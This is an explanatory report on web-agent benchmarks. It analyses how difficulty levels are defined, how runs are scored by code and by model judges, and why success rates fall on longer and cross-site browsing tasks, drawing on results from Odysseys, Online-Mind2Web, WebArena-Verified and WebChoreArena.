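# Web agents on multi-site browsing tasks: why success falls as websites and steps are added

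## What a web agent does in a task that crosses several websites

A web agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a request in ordinary language, such as finding a product, filling in a form or planning a trip. A language model chooses the actions, and the surrounding software, called the harness, carries them out in the browser. Web agents finish short tasks on one website far more often than long tasks that need several. Most explanations of that gap start from how the agent works. It takes small actions, one page at a time, and can use what it found on one site at the next only if that information is in its record of the run.

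Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish browser agents, which click and type as a person would, from API agents, which send structured requests directly to a site's server through an interface for programmers. These interfaces often cover search and lookup but not the steps that complete a task. A travel site, for example, may provide flights and prices this way but handle seat selection, baggage and refunds only on its web pages. An agent that has to complete the whole task therefore still needs a browser.

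### The agent loop

The harness first sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one action or a short series of them. The harness carries these out in the browser and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Each call to the model is one agent step. The loop ends when the model replies with a plain answer instead of an action, or when the run reaches its step budget, the maximum number of steps the operator allows.

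At each turn, the model can receive a page in several formats. A common one is the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documentation for Claude, the model receives a page as lines such as "link 'Pricing' [ref_5]" and clicks the link by giving its reference number. The harness can also send the page's plain text, or a screenshot on which the model picks a point by its pixel coordinates. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, also supports HTML source and screenshots with labeled elements. The tree often omits maps and other content drawn as graphics, while a screenshot covers only the part of the page in view. Reference numbers expire when the page changes, so the model then has to read the page again.

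A web agent can take the same actions as a person: load an address, click, type, scroll, fill in a form field, and open or switch tabs. Claude can return several actions in one turn, and the harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. OpenAI also lets the model write a short program that controls the browser, so one call can contain loops and conditions as well as clicks. OpenAI recommends this method for its GPT-6 Astra model.

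After every turn, the harness adds the model's reply and the browser's response to the history, which is included in the next call and grows quickly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide to its screenshot-based controls, says one screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the small units in which a model processes text and images, so a hundred would take 100,000 to 180,000. Full accessibility trees can be far larger. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026) puts a single tree at 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. At the low end, ten pages would fill a 200,000-token context, which is everything the model can take into account when it chooses its next action. That figure assumes the harness passes on whole pages, but Anthropic tells developers to cap a page reading at 50,000 characters and lets the model ask for one part of the page.

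On long runs, the harness still has to remove some of the earlier history. For older Claude models, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots and clearing the rest every 25 turns. For the newest models, it recommends compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary. With either method, a flight time that appeared only in an old screenshot can be lost unless the model wrote it down.

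The browser holds a separate state, including open tabs, logins, and the contents of a shopping cart. OpenAI warns developers that resuming the model's conversation does not restore this state. The model's history can also stop matching the browser's state during a run. Gaur and Lane describe a hypothetical shopping task in which a cookie notice covers the "Add to Cart" button. The agent dismisses the notice, wrongly concludes that it has added the headphones, and goes to an empty cart. Their paper contains no experiments, so the example only illustrates how the mismatch can arise. However, Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking.

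### A trip that needs five websites

Many tasks in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks on real websites, are chains of short browsing errands. One of its sample menus contains a flight search from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles International Airport (LAX), a drive-time check, a hotel near an airport and a car rental. Suppose a traveller going to Santa Barbara wants all four and asks for the itinerary in an online document. The times below are invented.

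| Planned step | What it needs from earlier | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flight | Cities and dates in the request | Arrival at LAX at 12:20 a.m. on 13 March; return flight at noon on 16 March |
| Check the drive time | Arrival airport | Two hours to Santa Barbara, too far to drive that night |
| Book a hotel near the airport | Airport, arrival time, drive time | A room for the night of 12 March, with address and price |
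| Compare rental cars | Airport, hotel check-out, return flight | A car from the morning of 13 March to the morning of 16 March |
| Write the itinerary | Everything above | The finished document |

The hotel date is the easiest to get wrong. The plane lands on 13 March, but the traveller needs a room for the night of 12 March. An agent that copies the landing date into the hotel search will find rooms at normal prices for the wrong night, and no error message will appear.

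A mistake affects only the later steps that use the wrong value. If the agent picks a flight into Burbank, another airport in the Los Angeles area, but notes the airport as LAX, the drive time, hotel and car are wrong. If it misreads the return date, the car rental is wrong but the hotel is still right. If it misreads the car price, only the total in the itinerary is wrong.

The number of websites is thus a poor guide to how much information an agent must carry between them. In one of the easier tasks that Jang and colleagues print, the agent must find a Brussels sprouts recipe, the colour options of a cooking pot and a video about installing a dishwasher. The task crosses at least three sites, but a mistake on one has little effect on the others. The team instructed a language model to compose tasks from the errands so that at least 30% of the steps depended on an earlier step's output.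 A six-step task therefore needs only two dependent steps.

An agent can also copy every value correctly but lose track of what to do with them. Jiang and colleagues asked a browser agent to choose museums and hotels in Anchorage and rank the hotels by their total distance to all the museums. The agent should have added up each hotel's separate distances to the museums, but it made the museums stops on a single route and used that route's length. The answer looked plausible, and again no click had failed. This is a single case from a paper that argues for replacing clicks with ready-made functions, so it doesn't show how often the error happens.

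### Agent steps and planned steps

The written plan for the trip has five subgoals, and each takes the agent many steps. For the hotel alone, the agent may have to open the site, close a notice, enter the area, set two dates, filter the results, open a listing and check its distance from the airport. Jiang and colleagues estimate that booking travel can take tens of interactions, and that work across several sites can easily pass a hundred steps.

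Neither agent steps nor planned steps are a fixed unit. Jang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned 2.03 actions per call on average, and as many as 24 in one call, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 always returned exactly one. At those rates, 60 actions would count as about 30 agent steps for GPT-5.4 and 60 for Opus 4.6. An agent that writes code can reduce the count further. The number of planned steps depends on how the writer of the plan divides the task. The writer could, for example, have listed the outward and return flights separately. A statement that success falls "with each step" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of step is meant. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes a way to connect the two, in which a judge labels every agent step with the subgoal or subgoals it serves and records whether the step made progress.

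### How testers score a run

The oldest method checks the final state with code. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes three such checks in WebArena, a widely used benchmark. The first compares the agent's answer with a stored answer, the second compares the last page's address with the expected one, and the third looks for the expected change on the page. For the trip, the third check could look up the reservation and confirm the hotel and the night.

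Scoring by code is consistent, but it can be too strict. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers rechecked failed runs and needed a rule for correcting the score when the program had rejected a right answer because of its formatting or an overly literal text match. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena Verified, a revised version of the benchmark with audited tasks and reference answers. For some tasks, it also checks that the browser sent a particular request to the site. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), this check does not suit an agent that gets the same result without that request, because it tests the route as well as the outcome.

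If a task is scored only at the end, an agent that fails on the flight search gets the same zero as one that fails on the last line of the itinerary. *StressWeb* (2026) deals with this by running coded checks at milestones, such as reaching the right page or completing the required fields.

Many tasks have no practical coded check, so testers use a second language model as the judge. It may give one verdict on the whole run or score it against a rubric, which is a list of separate requirements. Jang and colleagues call the judge once per requirement and give it the agent's full list of actions and every screenshot. The rubric score is the share of requirements the agent met, and the perfect rate is the share of tasks on which it met all of them. If the trip has six requirements and the agent misses only the hotel date, its rubric score is 83%, but the task adds nothing to the perfect rate.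 An agent that did this on every task would have an average rubric score of 83% and a perfect rate of zero.

Rubrics appear to make the judge more reliable. On 120 runs by Opus 4.6, Jang and colleagues found that a rubric judge agreed with people 92.6% of the time on whether a task was perfect, compared with 75.2% for a judge that gave a single overall verdict. Other results are less encouraging. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which covers general software use, a model judge and a coded checker both scored 120 runs using the same checklists. The coded checker matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95. The model judge agreed with people on 92.2% of the individual items, but one misjudged item can be enough to change the verdict on a task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tests judges on one requirement at a time,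 also concludes that they need to become more robust.

An agent can also get a full score for a bad answer. In one run that Jang and colleagues present as a success, the user wanted the next three classes at a yoga studio in Fresno. The studio's site blocked access, so Opus 4.6 took the timetable from an internet archive. The run scored 100%, even though the archived page was from June 2024 and about two years old.

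### Copies of websites and the live web

Testers can run a benchmark on their own copies of websites or on the public web. WebArena is self-hosted, so testers can reset the sites after each run to show every agent the same pages, and they can use code to inspect the result. A copied airline site would show the 12:20 a.m. arrival every time, and the agent could reserve a room without involving a real hotel.

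On the live web, a flight may sell out between two runs, and a stored answer soon goes out of date. A site may also demand a login or block the agent. Jang and colleagues filtered out tasks that needed a login and designed theirs around browsing and comparing rather than completing purchases. In a live test like theirs, "book a hotel" would become "choose a hotel and leave its page open". They instruct their judge to record a failure if a site's block prevents the agent from meeting a requirement.

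Gaur and Lane point out that simulated sites have no cookie notices, session timeouts or content that reloads unexpectedly, all of which make real sites harder. Results from self-hosted tests therefore reflect the agent's own mistakes more than live results do, but live results are closer to what a user would get. A low live score alone does not show whether the agent or the website was at fault.

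Researchers have used several methods to study why success falls on tasks with more steps and websites. Benchmark comparisons measure the size of the decline, although tasks with more websites usually differ in other ways too. Researchers also use probability theory to calculate how repeated small errors would affect success under stated assumptions. Controlled experiments keep the work the same and change the conditions of the run. Measurements on the live web count blocks and page changes. Run records show where particular attempts went wrong, but the cause still has to be inferred. Tests of remedies change one part of the system, such as the step budget or the agent's memory, and measure whether more tasks succeed.

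## How difficulty is assigned by the number of steps and websites

Odysseys, the benchmark behind the trip example above, sorts tasks by difficulty using the number of planned steps and the domain spread, the number of different website domains a task requires. Scores drop steeply from one level to the next. But the levels also differ in how their tasks were created, so steps and websites may not explain the whole drop.

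### How Jang and colleagues built Odysseys

Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, and gave them a desktop application that read their Chrome history. Chrome groups page visits into "journeys", each roughly covering one errand. For each journey, participants picked the page that marked success, described the errand as they would to an AI tool, and said whether it was feasible and whether they would want to hand it over. The team collected 2,380 labelled journeys.

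A language model compared the labels with the pages participants had visited and classified 71.8% of them as inaccurate. A participant might write "find a good laptop" when the history held a single product page. The model wrote new labels that matched the pages. The researchers then reviewed the journeys by hand and removed those that were infeasible, of low quality or behind a login, which left 696 (29.2%). Because journeys behind a login were removed, no level of Odysseys includes signing in to several accounts.

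The remaining journeys were mostly short errands on one site. To make long tasks, the team grouped journeys on similar subjects and gave GPT-5.4 12 to 24 from related groups. The model selected some, put them in order, and wrote the request, the step plan and the rubric. The team rejected any task that used fewer than two sites or had an incomplete rubric, and any that GPT-5.4 itself scored below 2 out of 5 for coherence. This process produced 90 tasks. The team wrote another 30 from its own queries, and a separate process added 80 more, all hard.

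After the chaining, a language model rewrote the tasks as conversational requests that name particular sites and regenerated the step plans in the same pass. The benchmark has 45 easy, 46 medium and 109 hard tasks, each starting from a Google search page.

### The rule for easy, medium and hard

According to the paper, an easy task has at most 5 steps and fewer than 3 domains. A medium task has 6 to 8 steps or at least 4 domains, and a hard task exceeds both. These counts refer to the steps planned for a task, not the steps an agent takes. Hardly any run in the benchmark met all its requirements within its first 15 agent steps.

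As written, the rule has no level for a task with 5 steps on 3 domains, probably because of a misprint. Jang and colleagues allow easy tasks to involve 3 domains on the project's website, as they did in an earlier draft.

"Exceeds both" is harder to interpret because it could mean more than the easy limits of 5 steps and 3 domains, or more than the medium limit of 8 steps. The table below allows easy tasks up to 3 domains and puts any task that fits two levels in the harder one.

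| Planned steps | Domains | If hard means over 5 steps and over 3 domains | If hard means over 8 steps and at least 4 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Easy | Easy |
| 5 | 4 | Medium | Medium |
| 7 | 3 | Medium | Medium |
| 7 | 5 | Hard | Medium |
| 9 | 3 | No level | No level |
| 9 | 5 | Hard | Hard |

A sample prompt in the paper specifies a task for GPT-5.4 to generate with "6 steps, hard difficulty". This is possible only if hard means more than 5 steps and more than 3 domains, so the team probably intended this definition. Even so, the definition leaves long tasks on few sites without a difficulty level.

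The rule also doesn't specify what counts as a domain. One of the two printed easy tasks, a series of kitchen errands that begins with a Brussels sprouts recipe, needs three domains, not counting Google. The other takes the weather in Baltimore from Google, then uses Wunderground and two pages of the National Weather Service, for three domains including Google. Both tasks are easy if the limit is three and Google counts only when it supplies an answer. Under a limit of "fewer than 3", the kitchen task would not qualify as easy.

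A more serious weakness is that one planned step can involve any amount of work. One of the printed hard tasks is a summer trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. The agent has to choose a game at each stadium, compare flying with driving between them, find a hotel and a restaurant near each one, and put it all in a document. The next table compares this task with the kitchen errands and the trip to Santa Barbara. The counts come from the wording of the requests, and the team's step plans may divide the work more finely.

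| Task | Level in Odysseys | Planned steps | Domains | Separate lookups | Longest chain of dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen errands | Easy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Trip to Santa Barbara | None (illustration) | 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Thirty stadiums | Hard | 5 | 5 | 119 | 3 |

On this count, the stadium trip and the Santa Barbara trip have the same number of planned steps, so the rule would make both medium. But the stadium trip involves 30 games, 29 legs of travel, 30 hotels and 30 restaurants. Its steps also depend less on one another, because each hotel search needs only the date and place of one game. An agent could fail the stadium trip by running out of time and the Santa Barbara trip by carrying one wrong date forward, and a count of planned steps doesn't reflect this difference.

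### Results by level

Jang and colleagues ran each model for at most 100 agent steps per task. The table gives the perfect rate for five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |
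| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Opus 4.6 completed 44 of the 45 easy tasks, 33 of the 46 medium ones and 12 of the 109 hard ones. The differences between models on hard tasks are based on very few successes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with public weights, completed five hard tasks and GPT-5.4 completed four.

A perfect rate can fall simply because a task has more requirements to miss, and the easy tasks do have fewer. *WebAnything* (2026), which tests a trained model on the easy tasks, counts 208 requirements in 44 tasks, or about 4.7 each. The 80 tasks from the separate process have about 6.6 each, based on the totals before and after the team added them. But the scores on individual requirements fell too. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on 97.8% of the easy tasks, so it must have met at least 97.8% of the requirements per task on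 average. On hard tasks it averaged 53.2%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 33.8%.

The step limit accounts for some of the fall in success. Opus 4.6 reached the 100-step limit on 39% of all tasks, and doubling the limit raised its overall perfect rate to 76.5%.

The scores also depend on the rubric judge, which agreed closely with people on whether a run was perfect. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.849, compared with 0.508 for the judge that gave a single overall verdict. When the rubric judge rated a run perfect, people agreed about 90% of the time.

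These figures may not cover most of the hard level. In the earlier draft, Jang and colleagues had people check Opus 4.6's runs on all 120 tasks then in the benchmark. The final paper again reports a check of 120 Opus 4.6 runs. If those runs cover the same tasks, no one has compared the judge with people on the 80 hard tasks added later.

How hard each difficulty level is depends heavily on the model. UI-Venus-2-27B, described in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), reached a perfect rate of 66.3% on the whole benchmark, 21.8 points above the strongest model it was compared with. Easy and medium tasks together make up only 45.5% of the benchmark, so it must have completed many hard ones. The untrained baseline model in *WebAnything*, however, completed only 2 of the 45 easy tasks.

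### Where the hard tasks came from

The levels of Odysseys differ in more than the number of steps and domains. When GPT-5.4 composed a task from the menu of errands, its instructions specified both a target difficulty and a number of steps, so it could have made each step of a "hard" task more demanding as well as adding steps.

The 80 later tasks are a bigger problem because they make up 73% of the hard level. To create them, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one browsing journey at a time and asked it to expand each into a hard task. For example, checking a price at one bagel shop could become a comparison of several popular shops. The researchers asked for explicit counts and for work that was "plausibly multi-hour because the work itself is genuinely deep", but they set no minimum number of planned steps or domains. A second model call screened the results down to 567 candidates, and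 people picked the 80 that best matched the kind of hard task the team wanted.

Most hard tasks thus came from a process designed to produce hard tasks, while none of the easy or medium ones did. The other 29 hard tasks may also differ in origin from the easy and medium ones. The first version of the benchmark had 90 composed tasks and 30 that the authors wrote, and it had 91 easy and medium tasks and 29 hard ones. The authors could therefore have written nearly all the hard tasks, but Jang and colleagues do not give the difficulty levels by origin.

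The results still suggest that the 80 added tasks did not cause the drop by themselves. In the earlier draft, which did not include them, Opus 4.6 met an average of 57.7% of the requirements on the 29 hard tasks and 82.9% on the whole benchmark. In the longer test of the final version, it had completed about 10% of 76 hard tasks that appear to come from the added set by its hundredth step. That is close to its 11.0% for all hard tasks, so the older ones can't have been much easier for it.

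The hard tasks are therefore hard whatever their source, but it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from extra steps, extra websites or the number of items to look up in each step. To separate these effects, testers would need to compare, for example, five-step tasks on two websites with five-step tasks on five websites, with the same number of lookups in each task. The three difficulty levels in Odysseys do not allow this comparison, because a task can be rated medium for its number of steps or websites, but hard only for both.

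### Counting a person's steps

Online-Mind2Web, an older live-web benchmark, uses a simpler rule, setting each task's difficulty by the number of steps a human annotator takes to complete it (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *An Illusion of Progress?*). Its 300 tasks on 136 websites include 83 easy tasks (up to 5 steps), 143 medium tasks (6 to 10) and 74 hard tasks (11 or more). The team started each run at a set web address and told agents not to use Google Search, so the levels mainly reflect the number of steps within a site.

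The original results are now out of date, since the agents are from 2024 and early 2025. Averaged over six agents, success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Combined with the overall scores, these drops imply success rates of roughly 66% on easy tasks, 34% on medium and 19% on hard. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks but only about 43% of the rest. OpenAI's Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks and about 53% of the rest. People graded every run, so these drops do not depend on a model judge.

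Success therefore fell with length even when agents did not have to combine several websites. But step limits may have enlarged the drop, because three of the agents had to stop after 25 steps and Claude 3.7 after 50. Operator, which explored more, took 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotator on the tasks it completed. At that rate, a task that took the annotator ten steps would take 26, which is over the 25-step limit.

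Unlike a written plan, a person's step count records a route someone actually followed, and it does not change with how a writer divides the task. It also reflects differences between websites. Xue and colleagues point out that the same goal can be much more complex on one site than on another, and a plan with the step "book a hotel" would not show that difference. But the count leaves out reading, such as comparing twenty prices on a page without clicking, and anything the annotator already knew about where to look.

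### Agent steps and the depth of a task

A count of the agent's own steps depends heavily on the agent, though it seems a more direct measure of difficulty. In Xue and colleagues' test, failed runs by the agents Operator, Claude 3.7 and Browser Use took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, often because the agent repeated actions or met an unexpected pop-up. A task can therefore look long because agents fail at it. The harness also affects scores. On a later leaderboard for the same benchmark, *Online Mind2Web*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 42.3% with one harness and 32.0% with another.

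Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, propose measuring a task's length in two parts, work and depth. They study agents that type commands into a terminal. Work is the number of operations a task needs, which they estimate by counting the lines in a reference solution. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next command.

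Researchers estimate a task's depth as the smallest turn limit under which either of two models succeeds. They try limits from 1 to 80, telling the agent the limit each time and stopping it when it has used its turns. Many tasks that look long are shallow. In one dataset, Google's Gemini took a median of eight turns on tasks with a median depth of one. A depth of one means an agent could issue every command at once without reading any output. Of 296 solved tasks from four model-generated datasets, 94% had a depth of three or less.

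Depth also predicted difficulty better than turns did. On 105 tasks that people had written or reviewed, deeper tasks had lower pass rates than shallower tasks with similar amounts of work (a rank correlation of -0.31). Once depth was accounted for, the number of turns did not improve the prediction. Only tasks high in both work and depth were harder than the rest.

In the same study, difficulty labels set during generation correlated with pass rates at only -0.07 to -0.11, while ratings by the people who wrote one dataset reached -0.46. This is a reason to distrust difficulty levels that a model is given as a target. The levels in Odysseys are clearly more reliable, since they separate the models' scores very well. But asking a model for a hard task does not guarantee one, so the human selection of the 80 tasks may have mattered as much as the instructions.

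Web tasks probably have more depth than terminal tasks of similar length, because an agent usually has to see a page before it can click anything on it. Much of that depth would come from ordinary navigation. For a task that spans several sites, it may be more useful to count the steps that need a result from the previous site, such as the five linked steps in the Santa Barbara example. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in desktop and web applications, similarly requires difficulty to come from steps that depend on one another, and excludes tasks that merely repeat an action or combine unrelated errands.

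### Hops, hours and exploration

For research questions, testers often count hops. A hop is a fact the agent must find before it can look for the next one. A question about the mayor of the city where a novelist was born has two hops, first the city and then the mayor. Each hop may lead to a new website. The count leaves out actions other than finding facts, such as filling in forms, setting filters and adding items to a cart. It is also a poor measure of how hard each fact is to find, since the first hop may take one search and the second forty.

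Measuring difficulty by human completion time avoids having to divide a task into units. It also includes the reading and comparing that a count of clicks leaves out. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page reports that 69.6% of the tasks take people more than an hour and that agents average over 250 steps. Odysseys has no measurement of human completion time, but the model that wrote its tasks was instructed to make them "multi-hour".

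An agent may quickly finish work that takes a person a long time. In one Odysseys run, GPT-5.4 researched ten knee surgeons and then filled a spreadsheet with a single paste, where a person would probably have copied the entries one by one. Agents can also take longer than people. A person closes a pop-up without thinking, but Xue and colleagues found that pop-ups were one of the main reasons failed runs went on so long.

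Two tasks with equally long solutions can also differ in how much searching they require. An agent that knows which page has the answer may need five clicks, while one that doesn't may have to look through dozens of pages first. The reference steps in Online-Mind2Web describe a route to the goal, so they tend to understate the searching required. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) scores exploration separately from execution and also measures how much of the information the agent covered. It can do so because its ten websites are self-hosted and run on a formal model that defines every state and action. The live web has no such model, so testers there can record how much an agent explored but can't easily measure how much exploration the task required.

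### Several dimensions, or the failures themselves

Some benchmarks vary several kinds of difficulty at once. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 934 model-generated tasks on self-contained websites. Each task has seven difficulty settings, including navigation depth, visual complexity and reasoning difficulty. Each setting has three values, and the task's overall level limits which values can be combined. Average accuracy over 14 model configurations fell from 73.9% at level 1 to 54.8% at level 2 and 28.1% at level 3.

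Longer navigation explains only part of that drop. When Yuan and colleagues removed the screenshots and gave Gemini 3 Pro only the page's underlying structure, its accuracy fell by 6.3 points at level 1 and by 23.2 points at level 3. The harder tasks therefore also depended more on what was visible on the page.

Other studies rate difficulty by how models perform on the tasks. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) ran five models five times each on 381 tasks from WebArena and called a task easy only if every model solved it in every run. Only 14 tasks were easy, while 209 were medium and 158 were hard. A task that was easy for one model was rarely easy for another, and including an old, weak model shrank the easy group further. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) selected 174 hard research questions by keeping those that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, both answered wrongly and that took o3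 at least 30 searches.

Labeling tasks as hard when models fail them identifies tasks that current models have trouble with, whatever the reason. This is useful when a benchmark has become too easy to tell strong models apart. However, it cannot show that task length or the number of websites lowers success. Models do worse on the hard group because the testers filled it with tasks that models had failed.

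## Benchmark scores on single-site, multi-site and longer tasks

Odysseys does not separate the effect of extra steps from that of extra websites, but other benchmarks provide some evidence on each. Some report success separately for single-site and multi-site tasks, and OSWorld 2.0 reports it by how long a task takes a person. Scores are usually lower on multi-site tasks and on longer ones. On WebArena, the best agents' success rate on multi-site tasks is about half their rate on single-site tasks. But in one test, several models did about as well on multi-site tasks as on single-site ones.

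### One website and several on WebArena

The most recent breakdown covers NorthCUA-Pro, a model that the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng trained to operate desktops and browsers. The company tested it on all 812 tasks of WebArena-Verified, the audited version of WebArena, with a limit of 100 agent steps per task (*NorthCUA Technical Report*, 2026).

| Websites used | Tasks | Completed | Success rate |
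|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 106 | 89 | 84.0% |
| Store administration | 182 | 151 | 83.0% |
| GitLab (software projects) | 180 | 131 | 72.8% |
| Shopping | 187 | 135 | 72.2% |
| Map | 109 | 77 | 70.6% |
| All single-site tasks | 764 | 583 | 76.3% |
| Cross-site tasks | 48 | 17 | 35.4% |

The two smaller models in the family, which the team analysed at an earlier stage of training, have a similar gap. NorthCUA-Mini completed 70.7% of the single-site tasks and 25.0% of the cross-site tasks, and NorthCUA-Nano completed 67.3% and 14.6%.

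Forty-eight tasks are a small sample. If they are a random selection of possible cross-site tasks, the 95% interval for NorthCUA-Pro's true success rate on such tasks is about 23% to 50%, compared with 73% to 79% for single-site tasks. The gap is therefore real, but it could be anywhere from 27 to 55 points. This range is probably too narrow, because many WebArena tasks are variants of a shared template, and an agent that fails one variant will often fail the others for the same reason.

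Overall scores barely reflect poor performance on cross-site tasks, which make up only 6% of the benchmark. An agent could fail all 48 and still score 94%. If NorthCUA-Pro had completed cross-site tasks as often as single-site ones, its overall score would have risen by 2.4 points, from 73.9% to 76.3%. In the same team's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.6% overall and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.3%, but these scores don't show how either model did on cross-site tasks.

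IBM's CUGA, a 2025 web agent, was among the best systems on the original WebArena. Jiang and colleagues cite a success rate of 61.7% for it overall and 35.4% on multi-site tasks, which works out at about 63% on the remaining tasks. On 48 multi-site tasks, 35.4% is 17 successes, the same number as NorthCUA-Pro achieved. The 12-point rise in the overall score therefore came from single-site tasks. Agents may still have made progress across sites, because the two agents may have completed different multi-site tasks and the audited version changed some tasks and checks.

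Errors in the original WebArena tasks may also have lowered CUGA's multi-site score. *WebChoreArena* reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three models had all failed, excluding any that used the map site. It found annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, in 75 tasks, eight of them cross-site. WebArena's task counts imply that only 29 cross-site tasks don't use the map, so the review found errors in about 28% of those, compared with 10% of the single-site tasks. Some of that difference may arise because the review covered only tasks that all three models had failed, and models fail cross-site tasks more often.

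Some benchmarks also grade multi-site tasks more strictly. According to *WebChoreArena*, MMInA (2025), an earlier benchmark of multi-hop tasks on real websites, checks both the final output and whether the agent visited pages in the intended order. An agent that found the right facts by another route could therefore lose credit for its route, which a single-site test might never check.

### How much the extra website explains

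Cross-site tasks in WebArena are also longer. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, Mini's cross-site runs had a median of 27.5 agent steps, compared with 10 for its single-site runs. Failed runs tend to be long, which raises the median for the group with more failures. But even among Mini's successful runs, the median was 17 steps across sites and 9 on a single site. Some of the gap in success may therefore reflect the extra steps rather than the move to another site.

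The 100-step limit probably does not explain most of the gap, since half of Mini's cross-site runs ended within 28 steps. Long runs can also succeed. Of NorthCUA-Pro's 600 successes, 24 took at least 50 steps, and the longest took 93.

A different mix of requests also can't explain much of the 41-point gap. NorthCUA-Pro completed 73.3% of the tasks that change something on a site, 75.4% of those that look up information and 71.7% of those that only require reaching a page. These rates are so close that even a very different mix in the cross-site group would account for only a few points.

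The scores can't separate the remaining possible causes. A cross-site task takes more steps, and the agent has to learn a second page layout and carry information from one site to the other. Jiang and colleagues cite CUGA's drop as evidence that agents struggle to combine websites by clicking and typing. The drop is consistent with that view, but it would also appear if clicking worked equally well on every site and longer tasks were harder.

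### Where extra websites did not lower success

*WebChoreArena* allows a somewhat fairer comparison because its single-site tasks are demanding too. It uses four of WebArena's sites and has 532 tasks, 65 of which need more than one site. The tasks are deliberately tedious. In one single-site task, the agent must go through a user's 600 most recent forum submissions and count how many went to each forum.

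The team ran each model in two harnesses, BrowserGym and AgentOccam, with a limit of 50 steps. The single-site rates in the table combine the results for the four sites.

| Model | BrowserGym, one site | BrowserGym, several sites | AgentOccam, one site | AgentOccam, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.3% | 38.5% | 35.0% | 3.1% |
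| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 35.4% | 39.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 50.1% | 35.4% | 48.4% | 21.5% |

In BrowserGym, three of the four models did about as well across sites as on one site. Claude 3.7 Sonnet even scored higher across sites, but with only 65 tasks, the difference could easily be chance. GPT-5, the strongest model, scored about 15 points lower across sites. People did no worse across sites, completing 57.1% of the cross-site tasks and 50.2% of all tasks. However, the eight students tested did only one task from each template, so their cross-site figure is based on about 15 tasks.

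In AgentOccam, every model did much worse on cross-site tasks. The contrast is clearest for Claude Sonnet 4, whose single-site scores in the two harnesses differ by about two points. It completed 25 of the 65 cross-site tasks in BrowserGym but only two in AgentOccam, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The harnesses differ in several ways that matter when a task moves between sites. BrowserGym has the model write notes at every step on what it wants to remember, while AgentOccam relies on summaries unless the model chooses to make a note. BrowserGym also lets the model switch tabs and open any address, while AgentOccam has no tab controls and can open only the home page by address. BrowserGym allows several actions per step and AgentOccam only one, so AgentOccam can do less within the same 50-step limit. *WebChoreArena* compares the harnesses as wholes, so its results don't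 show how much each difference contributes.

BrowserGym appears to be the exception. The team also tested ColorBrowserAgent, a harness designed for long browsing tasks, which completed 47.9% of all tasks but only 23.1% of multi-site tasks. OpenHands, a general agent toolkit, completed 33.1% of all tasks and 20.0% of multi-site tasks. The harness can therefore matter as much as the model on multi-site tasks.

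How the team developed the tasks may also have narrowed the gap in BrowserGym. They tested early ideas on a Claude-based agent and revised them to make the tasks suitably hard. They would have revised any single-site task that was too easy, so the single-site group lacks the quick lookups that raise single-site scores elsewhere. When a task on one site already requires a lot of memory, a second site may add little difficulty.

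On the shopping site, GPT-4o reached the page it needed in 81.1% of tasks but completed only 4.3%. GPT-5 reached it in 83.2% and completed 43.6%. The two models found the page about equally often, and the difference in completion came from the collecting, counting and comparing they had to do afterwards. On a subset of 102 tasks, GPT-5 did worst on those that required it to remember information from one page and use it on another, completing 38.8%. It completed 44.4% of the tasks that required collecting many items and 52.2% of those that required calculation. Most cross-site tasks also require using earlier information on a later page, but an agent can face the same problem within a single site.

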